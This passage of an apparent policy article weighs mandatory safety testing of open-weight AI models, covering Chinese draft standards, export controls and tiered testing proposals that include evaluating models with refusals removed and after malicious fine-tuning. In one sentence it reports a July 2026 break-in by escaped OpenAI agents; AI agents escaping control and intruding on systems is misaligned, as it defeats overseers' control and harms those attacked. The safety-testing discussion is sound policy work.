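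That could change as officials turn the guidance into standards. The Tribune reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that the government may set different rules for open-weight models based on their level of risk. So far, officials have allowed developers to release even the strongest open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers that officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and notes that such releases have spread Chinese technology around the world.

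Export controls might also restrict releases. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including some AI models, to its list of controlled exports. Companies must register exports of these technologies in advance while the list is still a draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration covers licensing a technology abroad, but it is less clear when an AI model counts as an export, especially if anyone can download it. Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says in the title of a brief listed on its *AI Safety in China* that the controls are "not the end of open weight". Registration records who receives a technology but doesn't require anyone to test it.

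### Should testing be mandatory?

The argument for legally requiring tests before release is that an open release can't be undone and voluntary testing is weak. The developer pays for the tests and loses time to its competitors, while other people bear most of the harm if a model helps a criminal. A company willing to test thoroughly may hesitate if its rivals can skip the work and publish first. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

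Supporters of open weights reply that the models also protect people. The Tribune gives the example of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026 because more tightly restricted US models had proved less useful. AISI says that open-weight models give users a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw, and that some of its own safety research needs access to weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips used to run them, but a defender whose provider cut off access during an attack would have reason to agree.

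These are good arguments for having open-weight models, but they count against mandatory testing only to the extent that testing delays or prevents useful releases. If Z.ai had spent four extra weeks testing GLM-5.2, it would have published the weights on 14 July instead of 16 June, and Hugging Face might not have had them when it needed them. A developer can shorten such a delay by starting the tests while it is still finishing the model, or reduce the effect on defenders by giving them early access during the tests.

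The cost of testing is a serious concern for small developers. Removing a model's refusals and allowing it more attempts at each task costs little, but expert staff, large fine-tuning runs and biology questions that aren't already online are expensive. If every small company had to pay for its own questions, many would stop publishing weights, leaving only a few large developers. A government institute could reduce the cost by building the tests once and running them for several developers.

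A rule can also exempt most releases from the expensive tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced systems. For testing, this could mean that every developer above a modest size runs cheap tests on its model with refusals removed. Only a model near an absolute danger threshold, or nearly as capable as the best existing open model, would also need malicious fine-tuning and outside evaluators. Most of the 857 Chinese releases would probably have needed only the cheap tests. The same piece suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users, but this seems less promising for the most dangerous models, because one leaked copy would make the restriction useless.

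National rules also have limited reach. A US law couldn't make Z.ai test a model in Beijing, and if it only slowed American developers, more US companies might build on untested Chinese models. The government could instead require tests before American businesses deploy an open-weight model or a US platform hosts it, wherever it was developed. This would protect the businesses and their customers and give foreign developers who want American users a reason to test. Attackers could still get the weights elsewhere, so reducing the risk from them would require similar rules in China.

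A badly written testing rule could be worse than none, because developers could satisfy it with tests that miss the danger and then cite their compliance as evidence of safety. China's content tests show that a government can examine every major model before release and still learn little about its hacking skills. A useful rule would have to require testing after evaluators have removed the model's refusals and, for the most capable models, after fine-tuning with tools. It should also require the developer to give the regulator its thresholds before testing and its full results before publishing the weights. A public summary could leave out dangerous details, but it should name the model and list the modifications the evaluators tried.
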